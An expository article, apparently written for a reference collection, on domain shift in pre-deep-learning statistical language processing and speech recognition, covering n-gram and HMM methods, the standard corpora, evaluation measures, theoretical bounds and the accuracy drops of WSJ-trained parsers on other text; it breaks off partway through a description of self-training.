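# Domain shift failures in statistical language processing and speech recognition before deep learning

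## Statistical language and speech systems, and how they were scored

Domain shift is a difference between the data a computer system learned from and the data it is later used on. In language processing, it usually means a change in the kind of text or speech, which researchers call the domain, though they do not all draw the boundaries between domains in the same place. For example, a program that learned English grammar from newspaper articles may be given medical abstracts, or a speech recognizer built from recordings of people reading aloud may be given telephone calls. A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change of input that people handle easily.

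The systems covered here date from the late 1980s to about 2012, before deep learning took over. They parsed sentences, labelled words, translated text and transcribed speech, using probabilities estimated from large collections of text or recordings (corpora). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the field's standard textbook, now puts hidden Markov models and statistical parsing in web-only appendices, though the simplest statistical model of word sequences still has a main chapter. The statistical systems had replaced programs built on hand-written rules, which tended to fail on sentences that the rule-writers had not foreseen. The statistical systems' record is evidence on whether learning from data removed that brittleness or replaced it with brittleness tied to the dataset.

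### From hand-written rules to estimated probabilities

Speech researchers made the change first. In the early 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA funded recognizers that relied on expert knowledge of sounds, syntax and meaning, because the sounds alone are ambiguous. In many American dialects, for example, "writer" and "rider" are nearly identical. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, describe how a group at IBM came to abandon that approach. The group inherited a recognizer that scored candidate sentences with a complicated set of hand-tuned penalties and bonuses. It correctly recognized 35% of the test sentences and 77% of the words.

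The IBM group replaced the penalties and bonuses with probabilities. Two members spent several weeks setting the initial values by hand, and with those values the search ran so slowly that it finished only 10 of 100 test sentences, 2 of them correctly. The group then estimated the values from recordings. With the smallest training set the system decoded 77 of the 100 sentences correctly, and with the largest, about five times the size, it decoded 83. Next the group began removing linguistic knowledge. With a single pronunciation per word, the trained system still got 75 sentences right. When each word's pronunciations were replaced with its spelling, read letter by letter, it got 43, which was still better than the original system. The task was so small that the original system's artificial grammar fitted on one sheet of paper. The results were clear enough for the group to continue in this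 direction, and by the summer of 1977 it had reached 95% of sentences.

Researchers on written language followed in the late 1980s. Church and Mercer attribute the change to cheaper computing, a sudden abundance of machine-readable text, and new pressure from funders for deliverables and numerical evaluation. Church worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and Mercer at IBM, so their account comes from the side that prevailed. A statistical program returned an answer for almost any sentence, even if a shallow one, while a rule-based program might return none. It also ranked the alternatives instead of just listing them. Laboratories could run their programs on the same material and compare the results. Every paper with recognition results at the field's main 1988 conference used Resource Management, a shared speech corpus released only a few months before the submission deadline.

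### Training by counting

A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, article and so on, is the simplest example of the method. Church (1988), in *A Stochastic Parts Program and Noun Phrase Parser for Unrestricted Text*, built one from the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English that annotators had labelled by hand over many years. His example sentence is "I see a bird". Every word in it is ambiguous in a dictionary, since "I" and "a" are also names of letters, "see" is a noun in "the Holy See", and "bird" has a rare use as a verb. Grammar does little to resolve this, because a parser that accepts "city school committee meeting" as a string of four nouns cannot rule out reading "I see a bird" the same way.

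The program chooses labels using counts from the corpus. "See" occurs 772 times, 771 of them as a verb, so the estimated probability that "see" is a verb is 771/772. Church calls this a lexical probability. A contextual probability scores how well a label fits its neighbours. An article followed by a noun occurs 53,091 times, and a verb precedes that sequence 3,412 times, so the contextual probability of a verb there is 3,412/53,091, or 0.064. For a noun it is 629/53,091, or about 0.012. The program multiplies the lexical and contextual probabilities along the sentence and picks the labelling with the highest product. Three of the four words have two candidate labels in the corpus and "bird" has one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 labellings to compare. Since a contextual probability spans only three neighbouring labels, the program can drop a partial labelling as soon as another with the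 same nearby labels has a higher product, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.

Church and Mercer give a common variant, which multiplies the probability of each word given its label by the probability of each label given the two labels before it. They suggest thinking of the first set of probabilities as a dictionary and the second as a grammar. Both come from the corpus, so labelling a different million words would have given the program a different dictionary and a somewhat different grammar.

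The same kind of counting yields a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. An n-gram model uses only the preceding n − 1 words, which means one word for a bigram model and two for a trigram model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give counts from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33. "To" occurs 2,417 times and "spend" follows it 211 times, which gives an estimate of 0.087. The first estimate perhaps reflects how people make requests in general, while the second seems specific to people choosing restaurants.

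Most possible word sequences never appear in any corpus, and a raw count would give them a probability of zero, which would rule out every sentence containing one. Smoothing moves some probability from events the corpus contains to events it lacks. Church did this for individual words. "Cans" occurs five times in the Brown corpus, always as a plural noun, but the dictionary also allows a verb, so he added one to each count and got probabilities of 6/7 for the noun and 1/7 for the verb. For word sequences, a common remedy is back-off. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes a version in which frequent trigrams keep their counted probabilities, rare ones have theirs slightly reduced, and the freed probability goes to unseen trigrams in proportion to their bigram probabilities. Bigrams can back off to single words in the same way.

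Smoothing prevents zeros, but it cannot supply information missing from the corpus. Most of the vocabulary is rare, with some 40,000 words in the Brown corpus occurring five times or fewer, and counts of such words vary wildly with the choice of text. Church and Mercer split the Brown corpus into ten equal parts and counted "Kennedy" 58, 57, 2, 12, 6, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0 times. If the word were scattered at random, the variance of those counts would be about 14, but it is 539. A model trained on the first two parts would predict 575 occurrences of "Kennedy" per million words, while one trained on the last three would have no examples of it. Differences between corpora are of the same order. "Imaginable" occurs 5.9 times per million words in a sample of the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.2 times per million in a collection of Department of Energy abstracts four times as large, and not at all in the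 Brown corpus. More text of the same kind makes such an estimate more stable, but no more accurate for other kinds of text.

### The parts of a speech recognizer

A speech recognizer of this period looks for the word sequence w that is most probable given the sound Y. By Bayes' rule, this is the w that maximizes p(Y|w) × P(w). The acoustic model estimates p(Y|w), how well the sound fits the words, and the language model estimates P(w), how likely someone is to say those words. Gales and Young describe the full process.

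The system first extracts features from the sound. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a window of about 25 milliseconds and reduces it to a vector of around 40 numbers. These numbers describe how the sound's energy is distributed across frequencies, on a scale that approximates the ear's response, and how that distribution is changing.

The acoustic model is a set of hidden Markov models (HMMs), one for each basic speech sound, or phone. English needs about 40 phones. An HMM is a chain of states, usually three per phone, and at every 10-millisecond step the model either stays in its state or moves to the next. Each state has a probability distribution over feature vectors. The states are hidden because a recording contains only the sound and doesn't mark where one state ends and the next begins. A tagger has the same structure, with labels as the hidden states and words as the observed signal.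 Because the states are hidden, training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the forward–backward algorithm uses the current parameters to compute how probable each state is at each moment of the training recordings. It then re-estimates every state's distribution from the vectors, weighted by those probabilities, so one vector can count fractionally toward several states. Each round fits the recordings at least as well as the last, until the fit reaches a peak, which may be only a local one.

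The sound of a phone depends on its neighbours, so the vowel of "mood" differs from that of "cool". Builders therefore gave each phone a separate model for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones, this makes 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 models, far too many to train on the available recordings, so they pooled similar states until a few thousand remained.

The pronunciation dictionary spells out words as phones, so that "bat" becomes /b/ /ae/ /t/. The system can never output a word missing from its vocabulary. The language model, typically a smoothed trigram model or a slightly longer one, is trained on text alone, without recordings. The final component, the search, extends many partial word sequences in parallel and discards the unpromising ones. Builders usually multiply the language model's score by a constant between 8 and 20, found by trial, because the raw scores of the acoustic model and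 the language model do not balance.

### The standard corpora

This work relied on a few shared corpora. The sizes of the first three below come from Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who built the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with syntactic analyses. The sizes of the last two come from Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997).

| Corpus | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
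| WSJ | *Wall Street Journal* text in the Penn Treebank, with a syntactic analysis of each sentence | about 1.06 million words |
| Brown corpus | American English prose, fiction and nonfiction | about 1.17 million words |
| ATIS (Air Travel Information System) | spoken requests for flight information | about 20,000 words in the Treebank |
| Resource Management | sentences read aloud, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications" | 4 hours of training speech, 109 speakers, 1,000-word vocabulary |
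| Switchboard | telephone conversations between two people on a set topic | up to 240 hours, up to 543 speakers |

For the Treebank, Marcus and colleagues had Church's tagger label the words and an older parser, Fidditch, draft the sentence structures. Annotators then corrected both. Correcting the word labels took 20 minutes per thousand words, against 44 for labelling by hand, and annotators disagreed with one another on 4.1% of words instead of 7.2%. Their corrected labels still differed from a carefully checked benchmark on about 4% of words. The "right answers" that researchers used to score their systems were therefore partly conventions and contained some errors, so a tagger that agrees with them 97% of the time is near the limit of what the score can measure.

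### Three measures

The F-score suits tasks where a system must find items, such as the phrases in a sentence or the names in an article. It combines precision, the share of the system's output that is right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the system found. Suppose an annotator marked 10 phrases in a sentence, and a parser proposes 8, of which 6 match. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. The F-score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a parser cannot score well by proposing everything or almost nothing.

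Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure for speech. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. For example, if the spoken sentence is "Are there fourteen ships at sea", from Resource Management, and the recognizer returns "There forty ships at the sea", it has deleted "are", substituted "forty" for "fourteen" and inserted "the". Three errors over six spoken words give a WER of 50%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. WER weights all errors equally, although the wrong number of ships would matter more to a naval officer than an extra "the".

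Perplexity scores a language model separately from any recognizer. It is the effective number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, and lower is better. For a text of N words it equals P(text)^(−1/N). If a model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. (The base-2 logarithm of perplexity, here 2 bits per word, is the cross-entropy; Gales and Young use the name "perplexity" for that logarithm.) Lippmann gives a perplexity of 10 for a spoken-digit recognizer that treats every digit as equally likely, and 60 to 1,000 for Resource Management, depending on how much grammar the recognizer uses. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so a figure means little without its test text. Jurafsky and Martin call perplexity the standard measure for neural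 language models too.

### Held-out data and the same-distribution assumption

A system can score perfectly on its training data by memorizing it, so researchers hold some data back for testing. Church and Mercer describe the routine of collecting two independent samples from a source, fitting the model on one and measuring it on the other. For one of their own measurements, both samples came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Jurafsky and Martin add a third portion, the development set, for trial runs during development, because anyone who tests repeatedly on the same data will start to tune the system to it.

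Training on one part of a corpus and testing on another assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If so, the test score is an unbiased estimate of how the system will do on further draws from that distribution, but not necessarily on draws from any other. The two parts of a split corpus are more or less alike by construction, so the score cannot show how much a system depends on that corpus. Independence is doubtful even within a single corpus. A name like "Kennedy" tends to recur within an article, so if sentences from one article land on both sides of the split, the test is easier than a new article would be.

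Researchers in the field knew that the choice of text matters. Jurafsky and Martin advise using a test set that resembles the intended use, such as chemistry lectures for a system that will transcribe chemistry lectures. At a 1991 conference on dictionary-making, John Sinclair and Randolph Quirk debated whether a corpus has to be balanced across kinds of text, and the audience voted that it does not. Church and Mercer also leaned against requiring balance. They argued that every corpus has quirks (the Canadian parliamentary record is full of "Hear! Hear!") and that throwing out whatever is odd might leave very little. They proposed a weaker condition, that the quirks of different corpora should be uncorrelated, so that a pattern found in several of them is probably a fact about the language. Researchers need several corpora to apply that test, so they could not apply it to a parser trained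 on WSJ alone.

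## What counts as a domain

When researchers tested a system outside its training corpus, they usually called the new text a new domain without saying what made it different. Very often a domain was just the corpus a text came from. Zhang and Wang complained in *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text* (2009) that their colleagues used the term for almost any dataset, however slightly it differed from the training data. The definitions researchers did offer conflict. Plank collects several in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016). John Blitzer and colleagues, who adapted part-of-speech taggers, attributed the differences between domains mostly to vocabulary, while David McClosky, who adapted parsers, used the term to mean a document's style, genre and medium. Plank herself sorted Dutch Wikipedia articles into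 ten domains by topic, including comics, nobility and sports, in *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains* (2010). A domain could also be a dialect, or a time period, since name taggers lose accuracy as their training text ages.

### Genre, register and topic

Linguists had their own terms for kinds of text, but used them no more consistently. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, tried to sort them out while labelling the 4,124 texts of the British National Corpus. In his usage, a genre is a category of texts that a culture recognizes by outward criteria such as purpose and audience. A register is the kind of language that goes with a situation, so wills and affidavits are different genres but share the legal register. Lee regards genre and register as two views of the same thing, and keeps "style" for the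 way an individual writes. "Domain" in the British National Corpus meant a broad subject field. The corpus had no other classification of written texts by kind, and its compilers had labelled poems, novels and plays all as "imaginative", so users could not separate them.

The linguist Douglas Biber classified texts by their linguistic features. In *Variation across speech and writing* (1988) and later work, he counted grammatical and lexical features and used factor analysis to find groups of features whose counts rise and fall together. Each group forms a dimension on which every text has a position. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns tend to occur together in narrative, so biographies are close to novels on that dimension despite being a different genre. Biber then grouped texts with similar positions into eight types, with names like "learned exposition" and "involved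 persuasion". These types cut across genres, and 29% of official documents were classified as "scientific exposition". Lee doubted that the dimensions were statistically stable and noted that other linguists had not adopted the eight types. Still, two corpora can be close on one of Biber's dimensions and far apart on another, which a single domain label cannot show.

Topic and genre usually change together when a system moves to a new corpus. In *What's in a Domain?*, Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015) separated them by collecting Arabic news articles and readers' comments on those articles, so that both genres covered the same five topics. They trained a statistical translation system on equal amounts of each genre, about six million Arabic words, and scored its English output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. News scored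 3.9 points higher than comments (19.9 versus 16.0), while topics differed by only 0.6 points on average.

Van der Wees and colleagues concluded that genre matters much more than topic, but their own breakdown complicates this. Politics had the highest score of any topic among the news articles, 21.3, and the lowest among the comments, 13.6, and these extremes nearly cancel in its average across genres. Within the comments, topics differed by up to 4.1 points, more than the overall gap between the genres. Dialect may have contributed, because the political comments included many Egyptian verb forms, apparently from discussions of Egypt's elections.

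### Web text and the variety space

Texts from the same medium can still differ widely in language. In *Parsing the Language of Web 2.0*, Foster (2012) listed the fact that "Web2.0 is not really a domain" as one of the obstacles to adapting parsers. Her examples from a single football forum include a long, properly punctuated complaint about managers who criticize referees and a post that begins "havent man c got a good team now".

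Plank measured the variation within one website. She trained a hidden Markov tagger on WSJ and tested it on two samples of Twitter posts that other researchers had collected. It labelled 96.6% of words correctly on held-out WSJ text, 90.3% on one Twitter sample and 66.0% on the other. The measured drop in accuracy on Twitter was therefore about 6 points or about 31, depending on the sample. The harder sample had many unusual sequences of word labels, and 52% of its words were missing from the training data, compared with 28% in the easier one.

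Plank therefore proposed treating a dataset as a sample from a "variety space" with many dimensions, which she writes as P(X, Y | V). X stands for the texts, Y for their labels, and V for all the hidden factors that shape them, such as dialect, topic, genre and the writer's age. A domain is then a region of this space with fuzzy edges, and some texts are more typical of it than others. The proposal explains why two samples with the same domain label can behave so differently, but it doesn't provide a way to measure anything because nobody knows all the factors. The survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) again found no common ground on the meaning of "domain" and recommended "variety" instead. Only the loosest definition, a kind of text or speech that researchers treat as one source of data, covers all of their experiments.

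### Changes in inputs, label frequencies and labelling rules

Learning theory has a stricter definition, in which a domain is a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs and labels. For a tagger, x could be a word with its neighbours and y the word's part of speech. The joint distribution is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each label is for that input. Two domains differ if their joint distributions differ, whether in P(x), P(y|x) or both.

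**Covariate shift** occurs when P(x), the distribution of inputs, differs between domains but P(y|x), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. For example, Twitter users write "ppl" for "people". A tagger's newspaper training data may not contain "ppl", but it is still a plural noun.

**The label frequencies change.** Plank cites a comparison in which imperatives were about a hundred times as common in a corpus of web text as in newswire. A tagger trained on newswire therefore learns that sentences rarely open with a bare verb, and it tends to tag "book" in "Book early" as a noun.

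**The labelling rule changes.** P(y|x) differs, so the same input needs a different label. In "i heart beltran", one of Foster's examples, "heart" is a verb meaning "love", but in newspapers it is nearly always a noun. Two teams of annotators with different guidelines may also label identical sentences differently, as happened in a 2007 competition on adapting parsers.

The categories overlap, and which one applies depends partly on the choice of x. If x is the single word "heart", the labelling rule has changed, but if x is the whole sentence, the rule may be the same and only the sentence new. The distinction matters in practice because researchers can find new words and constructions in unlabelled target text, but they cannot tell from it that a familiar input now needs a different label.

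### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier in a target domain. They treat classifiers with two possible outputs, such as a tagger that only decides whether a word is a noun. For any classifier h in a given family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A classifier's error on the target domain is at most its error on the source domain, plus half the divergence between the two domains, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both.

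An ordinary held-out test, such as one on unused WSJ articles, estimates the source error ε_S(h). The divergence d(S, T) is based on the rate at which two taggers from the family disagree on source text and the rate at which they disagree on target text. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of taggers. If one pair disagrees on 2% of words in WSJ and 12% in medical abstracts, and no other pair shows a bigger change, half the divergence is 0.10. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabeled text from both domains, though a finite sample adds a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

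The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single tagger can achieve. It is large when the same input needs different labels in the two domains, as "heart" does for a tagger that looks at single words. If the source error is 0.03 and λ is 0.04, the target error in this example is at most 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.17.

The proof compares h with h\*, the best single tagger for both domains. Wherever h is wrong on target text, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which the two taggers disagree on target text. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than the rate at which they disagree on source text. They can disagree on source text only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source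 errors. Adding these up gives the limit, where λ is the sum of h\*'s source and target errors.

The limit is hard to use because nobody can measure λ without labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues assume λ is small in realistic cases, because parts of speech and syntax depend on general properties of the language. They see no hope of learning a good target tagger from source data alone if λ is large, since no tagger in the family then does well on both domains.

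The divergence is also usually too hard to compute exactly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximated a related distance in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which gives an earlier version of the theory, by training a linear classifier to tell WSJ text from biomedical abstracts. If e is the classifier's error rate, the distance is 2 × (1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. With a tagger's usual features, about three million, the distance was 1.796, so the classifier misjudged only about 5% of the examples. The WSJ-trained tagger mislabelled 25.3% of the biomedical words. Putting this distance into the 2010 formula, which uses half of it (about 0.9), would give a limit on the tagger's error of at least 90%, far too loose to predict the result.

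The distance was more useful for comparing ways of representing the text, but making two domains look alike helps only if the representation keeps the information that separates nouns from verbs. Randomly compressing the features into 200 numbers reduced the distance to 0.223, but it destroyed much of what the tagger needed, and the target error rose to 56.1%. A compression learned from unlabelled text from both domains reached a similar distance, 0.211, while keeping the training loss fairly low, and the target error fell to 21.6%.

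### Measuring the distance between domains

Parsing researchers mostly used simpler measures. The unknown-word rate is the share of words in the new text that never occur in the training data, and the rate of unseen tag sequences is the same share for sequences of three part-of-speech tags. They also used average sentence length, which can be calculated without training data.

Zhang and Wang tested how well these measures predict accuracy on 97 samples of the Brown corpus, averaging 250 sentences each. They used four parsers trained on WSJ and a hand-written one, the English Resource Grammar, which uses WSJ statistics only to choose among its analyses. The table below gives the correlations with accuracy, where −1 would mean accuracy falls in exact proportion as the measure rises. The last column combines the three measures in a linear regression.

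| Parser | Sentence length | Unknown words | Unseen tag sequences | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikel | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| MST | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| Malt | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| English Resource Grammar | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.08 | 0.81 |

The parsers had different weaknesses. Long sentences hurt the English Resource Grammar most, because it often found no analysis for them, but unfamiliar tag sequences hardly affected it, because its rules did not come from WSJ. Malt, which builds its analysis through a series of local decisions, showed the opposite pattern. The distance between two domains therefore depends partly on the system being used.

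Zhang and Wang seem to overstate their result when they call parser performance "largely predictable" from the three measures. Correlations of 0.60 to 0.81 mean the measures account for 36% to 66% of the variation. Zhang and Wang also report the regression's results on the same 97 samples they fitted it to, so its predictions for new text would probably be worse.

Plank repeated the exercise in 2010 with three Dutch parsers and 95 Wikipedia articles, adding as a predictor the perplexity of a language model trained on the parsers' newspaper text. Perplexity predicted accuracy best, with correlations of −0.68 for MST, −0.57 for Malt and −0.33 for the hand-written parser Alpino. She calculated these after removing three articles about cycling races, which consisted mostly of lists of winners. With them included, the correlations for Malt and Alpino were close to zero. Unseen tag sequences had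 been the best predictor for Malt in English but did not predict accuracy in Dutch.

The unknown-word rate also looks like an unreliable predictor of accuracy in Plank's 2016 tagging experiments. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.70 across ten test sets, but no significant correlation remained without the three foreign-language sets and the harder Twitter sample. Rates from different researchers are also hard to compare, since Foster reports 2.8% unknown words for held-out WSJ text and Plank reports 20%. These measures can identify unusual text, but they don't reliably predict how much accuracy a system will lose on it.

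### Separating shift from difficulty

Differences in sentence length make parsing scores hard to compare across domains. Long sentences are harder to parse even within the *Wall Street Journal*, so a parser may score lower on a corpus of long sentences because the sentences are difficult rather than because the domain has changed. The usual experiment is to train a parser on the source domain, test it on both domains and report the drop in score, which cannot distinguish between these two causes.

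To separate the effect of domain mismatch from the difficulty of the target text, researchers can train a second system of the same kind on a similar amount of target-domain data and test it on the target too. Suppose a WSJ parser scores 90 on WSJ and 80 on medical abstracts, while a parser trained on medical abstracts scores 84 on them. Of the 10-point drop, 6 points reflect harder material, since even the medical parser scores only 84, and 4 points come from training on the wrong domain. If the target text is easier than the source, the raw drop understates the effect of the mismatch.

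A translation experiment by van der Wees and colleagues shows how much the difficulty of the text itself can matter. Their system was trained on equal amounts of news and comments, measured in words, but still scored 3.9 points lower on comments. Spelling errors made up 43% of the unseen words in comments, compared with 6% in news. If the system had been trained only on news, researchers could easily have blamed the whole gap on domain shift.

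Researchers have to check separately for differences in annotation rules. A system trained on the target domain also learns the target's labelling conventions, so comparing it with a system trained on other data counts any mismatch in conventions as part of the error caused by the wrong training data. To remove the mismatch, researchers have to annotate both corpora under the same guidelines or convert one set of labels to the other.

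Many target domains had too little annotated text to train a parser for comparison. Foster and her colleagues had 481 hand-analysed sentences from the football forum, which was enough to test a WSJ parser but far too few to train a new one. In such cases we know how far accuracy fell, but the causes are partly a matter of judgement. Human readers are another possible comparison, since a robust system should handle text that people find easy. Zhang and Wang observed that parser accuracy does not always follow how difficult people find a text.

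## Parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested on other text

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, usually as a tree of phrases. For about twenty years, researchers trained most English parsers on WSJ and scored them on a held-out part of it called section 23. They counted a phrase as correct if it covered the right words and had the right label, and reported the result as an F-score. The best parsers scored above 90. Fewer studies tested WSJ parsers on fiction, conversation, scientific abstracts and web pages. Most of this work was on English, but Plank compared Dutch parsers.

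### What a parser learns from a treebank

Many of these parsers were lexicalized, meaning that their probabilities depended on individual words as well as grammatical categories. *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (Collins, 1996) describes a simple one. It represents each phrase by its most important word, the head. In "John Smith, the president of IBM, announced his resignation yesterday", the head of the sentence is "announced", and "Smith", "resignation" and "yesterday" modify it. "President" modifies "Smith", "of" modifies "president", and "IBM" modifies "of". A separate model finds the simplest noun phrases, and the rest of the parse is a set of these links between words. The parser multiplies the probabilities of the links and picks the parse with the highest product.

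Collins estimates the probability of a link between two words by counting how often one modifies the other when both occur in the same training sentence. The raw proportion can be misleading. One WSJ sentence contains "sales" once and "of" three times, but only the first "of" modifies "sales", so the sentence suggests a probability of one third, which is far too low for such a common pair. Collins therefore keeps separate counts depending on the order of the two words, whether they are adjacent, whether a verb comes between them, and where the commas are. If each simple noun phrase counts as one word, 74% of the links in WSJ join adjacent words and 94% have no verb in between.

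Most possible pairs of words never occur in the training text, so the parser backs off to less specific estimates, much as an n-gram model does. If a pair occurs n times at a comparable distance, the parser gives that pair's own estimate a weight of n/(n + 1). It gives the remaining weight to an estimate that replaces one of the two words with its part of speech. If the training text lacks even those combinations, the parser uses only the two parts of speech. It can therefore still return a tree for unfamiliar text, but the tree rests on less specific evidence.

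Several of these ingredients could be specific to one corpus. A pair like "sales of" is presumably more common in business news than in novels. Punctuation and the frequencies of grammatical constructions may differ too. The parser also learns the annotators' conventions, because they produced its only examples of correct trees. Many of the counts are also tiny. In *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model*, Bikel (2004) examined a later parser of Collins's type, which estimated 727,930 probability distributions from 950,028 words of WSJ text. More than half of those distributions were estimated from a context that occurred only once.

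### How much grammar varies between kinds of text

In *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, Sekine (1997) compared the grammar of the 15 text categories in the Brown corpus. He broke the hand-checked parse trees into productions, each of which specifies the parts of one phrase. The most common production in press reports was a preposition followed by a noun phrase, which made up 8.4% of the total there but only 5.8% in romance fiction. The most common production in romance fiction was a noun phrase consisting of a single pronoun, at 9.5%.

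Some productions occurred mostly or entirely in one category. Of the 111 noun phrases built like "Vice President L.B. Johnson", 77 came from press reports. All 34 examples of the structure in "To the editor:" came from editorials, and 14 of the 16 noun phrases built like "St. John 3:8" came from religious writing.

To find out whether this affected parsing, Sekine trained one parser separately on equal samples of roughly 48,000 words from different sources, then tested it on four categories of non-fiction and four of fiction. The parser found 66.6% of the phrases in press reports with a grammar learned from other press reports, and 62.2% with one learned from fiction. In romance fiction, it found 66.4% with a grammar learned from the same category and 62.4% with one learned from non-fiction. A grammar learned from all eight categories was not the best for any of them. Because the parser had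 a general dictionary for unknown words and the trees all followed one annotation scheme, the differences must come largely from the grammar itself.

Larger amounts of other text were a poor substitute for text of the same kind. To match the grammar from 24 samples of press reports, Sekine needed three to four times as much mixed or non-fiction text. Press reports made up a quarter of the non-fiction, so 92 samples of it contained about 23 samples of press reports, and the other 69 apparently added nothing. Fiction required less extra text because its categories resemble one another. Less than twice as much general fiction was enough to match the romance grammar.

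Sekine concluded that anyone parsing a particular domain should build a grammar for it. This looked affordable because his parser's accuracy levelled off after 20,000 to 60,000 words of training text. A lexicalized parser has many more probabilities to estimate and would probably need more text. Most researchers wanted a single parser for every kind of text, partly because treebanks are expensive.

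### The fall from WSJ to Brown

*Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (Gildea, 2001) measured how well a lexicalized parser, an approximate copy of one of Collins's, performed when moved from WSJ to the Brown corpus. Michiel Bacchiani and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a different parser. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) gives both sets of F-scores, Gildea's for sentences of up to 40 words and the later ones for all sentences.

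| Parser | Trained and tested on WSJ | Trained on WSJ, tested on Brown | Trained and tested on Brown | Trained on both, tested on Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gildea | 86.4 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Bacchiani and colleagues | 87.0 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Gildea's parser lost 5.8 points on Brown, and training it on Brown recovered 3.4 of them. The Brown training set had roughly 20,000 sentences, compared with 40,000 for the WSJ, and a larger one would probably have raised the Brown-trained score. The 3.4 points therefore likely underestimate the loss from training on the wrong text, and the remaining 2.4 are probably not all due to Brown being harder to parse.

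Gildea's parser gained only 0.3 points when nearly a million words of WSJ text were added to some 370,000 words of Brown training data, which matched the test text. Bacchiani and colleagues gained 0.9 points by giving the Brown counts more weight than the WSJ counts.

The treebank covers only part of the Brown corpus. McClosky and colleagues describe that part as mostly general non-fiction in their introduction, but as primarily fiction when they list their data. The second description is correct. *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral* (Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues, 2012) lists the sizes of the treebank's eight Brown sections, and by those figures fiction and humour account for about 73% of the sentences and 66% of the words. Parsers trained on business news were therefore tested mainly on stories. They lost about six points, even though sentences in the fiction sections average 16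 to 17 words, compared with 23.5 in section 23 of WSJ, and should have been easier to parse in at least that respect.

Gildea found that removing all statistics about pairs of words from a lexicalized parser lowered its accuracy by only 0.5%. These statistics were an obvious possible cause of errors on other text, since they are the most specific thing such a parser learns. He thought removing them had little effect because a new sentence seldom contains a pair that the parser has enough examples of.

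Bikel repeated the experiment with a fuller copy of Collins's parser and found that it did use word pairs, but they made little difference because the probabilities were nearly the same without them. When the parser looked up a probability that could depend on a pair of words, it had a count for the pair only 1.49% of the time, which seemed to support the earlier explanation. But that figure included the many bad analyses the parser considered before its final one. For the structures it eventually chose, the figure was 28.8%. The median uncertainty about which word would come next in the tree was 3.8 bits, and knowing the word it modified typically removed less than 0.1 bits. Individual words helped more in predicting structure, such as what kinds of phrases a given verb takes.

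Bikel worked only with WSJ, so his results don't directly explain the drop on Brown. But if removing every word pair lowers the score by half a point, a shortage of familiar pairs can hardly account for a drop of nearly six points. Differences in how often constructions occur, which Sekine found to be large, and in how individual words behave are more plausible causes.

### Reranking and self-training

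McClosky and colleagues started from a stronger parser, written by Eugene Charniak. It scored 89.7 on WSJ and 82.9 on Brown. They then tried two techniques that required no Brown text.

The first was reranking. A parser can search the enormous number of possible trees efficiently only if its probabilities depend on small pieces of a tree. A reranker avoids this restriction by working on a short list. The parser produces its 50 most probable trees, and a second model scores each complete tree on more than a million features. One type of feature records whether the phrases joined by "and" have parallel structures. The model learns the weight of each feature from the hand-checked trees in WSJ, and the reranker picks the tree with the highest total. The short list usually contained a better tree than the parser's first choice. On a development portion of Brown, always picking the best of the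 50 would have raised the score from 82.6 to 91.9.

The second technique, self-training, has three steps:

1. Train the parser and the reranker on WSJ.
2. Use them to parse unlabelled text, in this case 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, and keep the top tree for each sentence.
3. Add these trees to the WSJ trees as if annotators had made them, and retrain the parser. The reranker stays the same.

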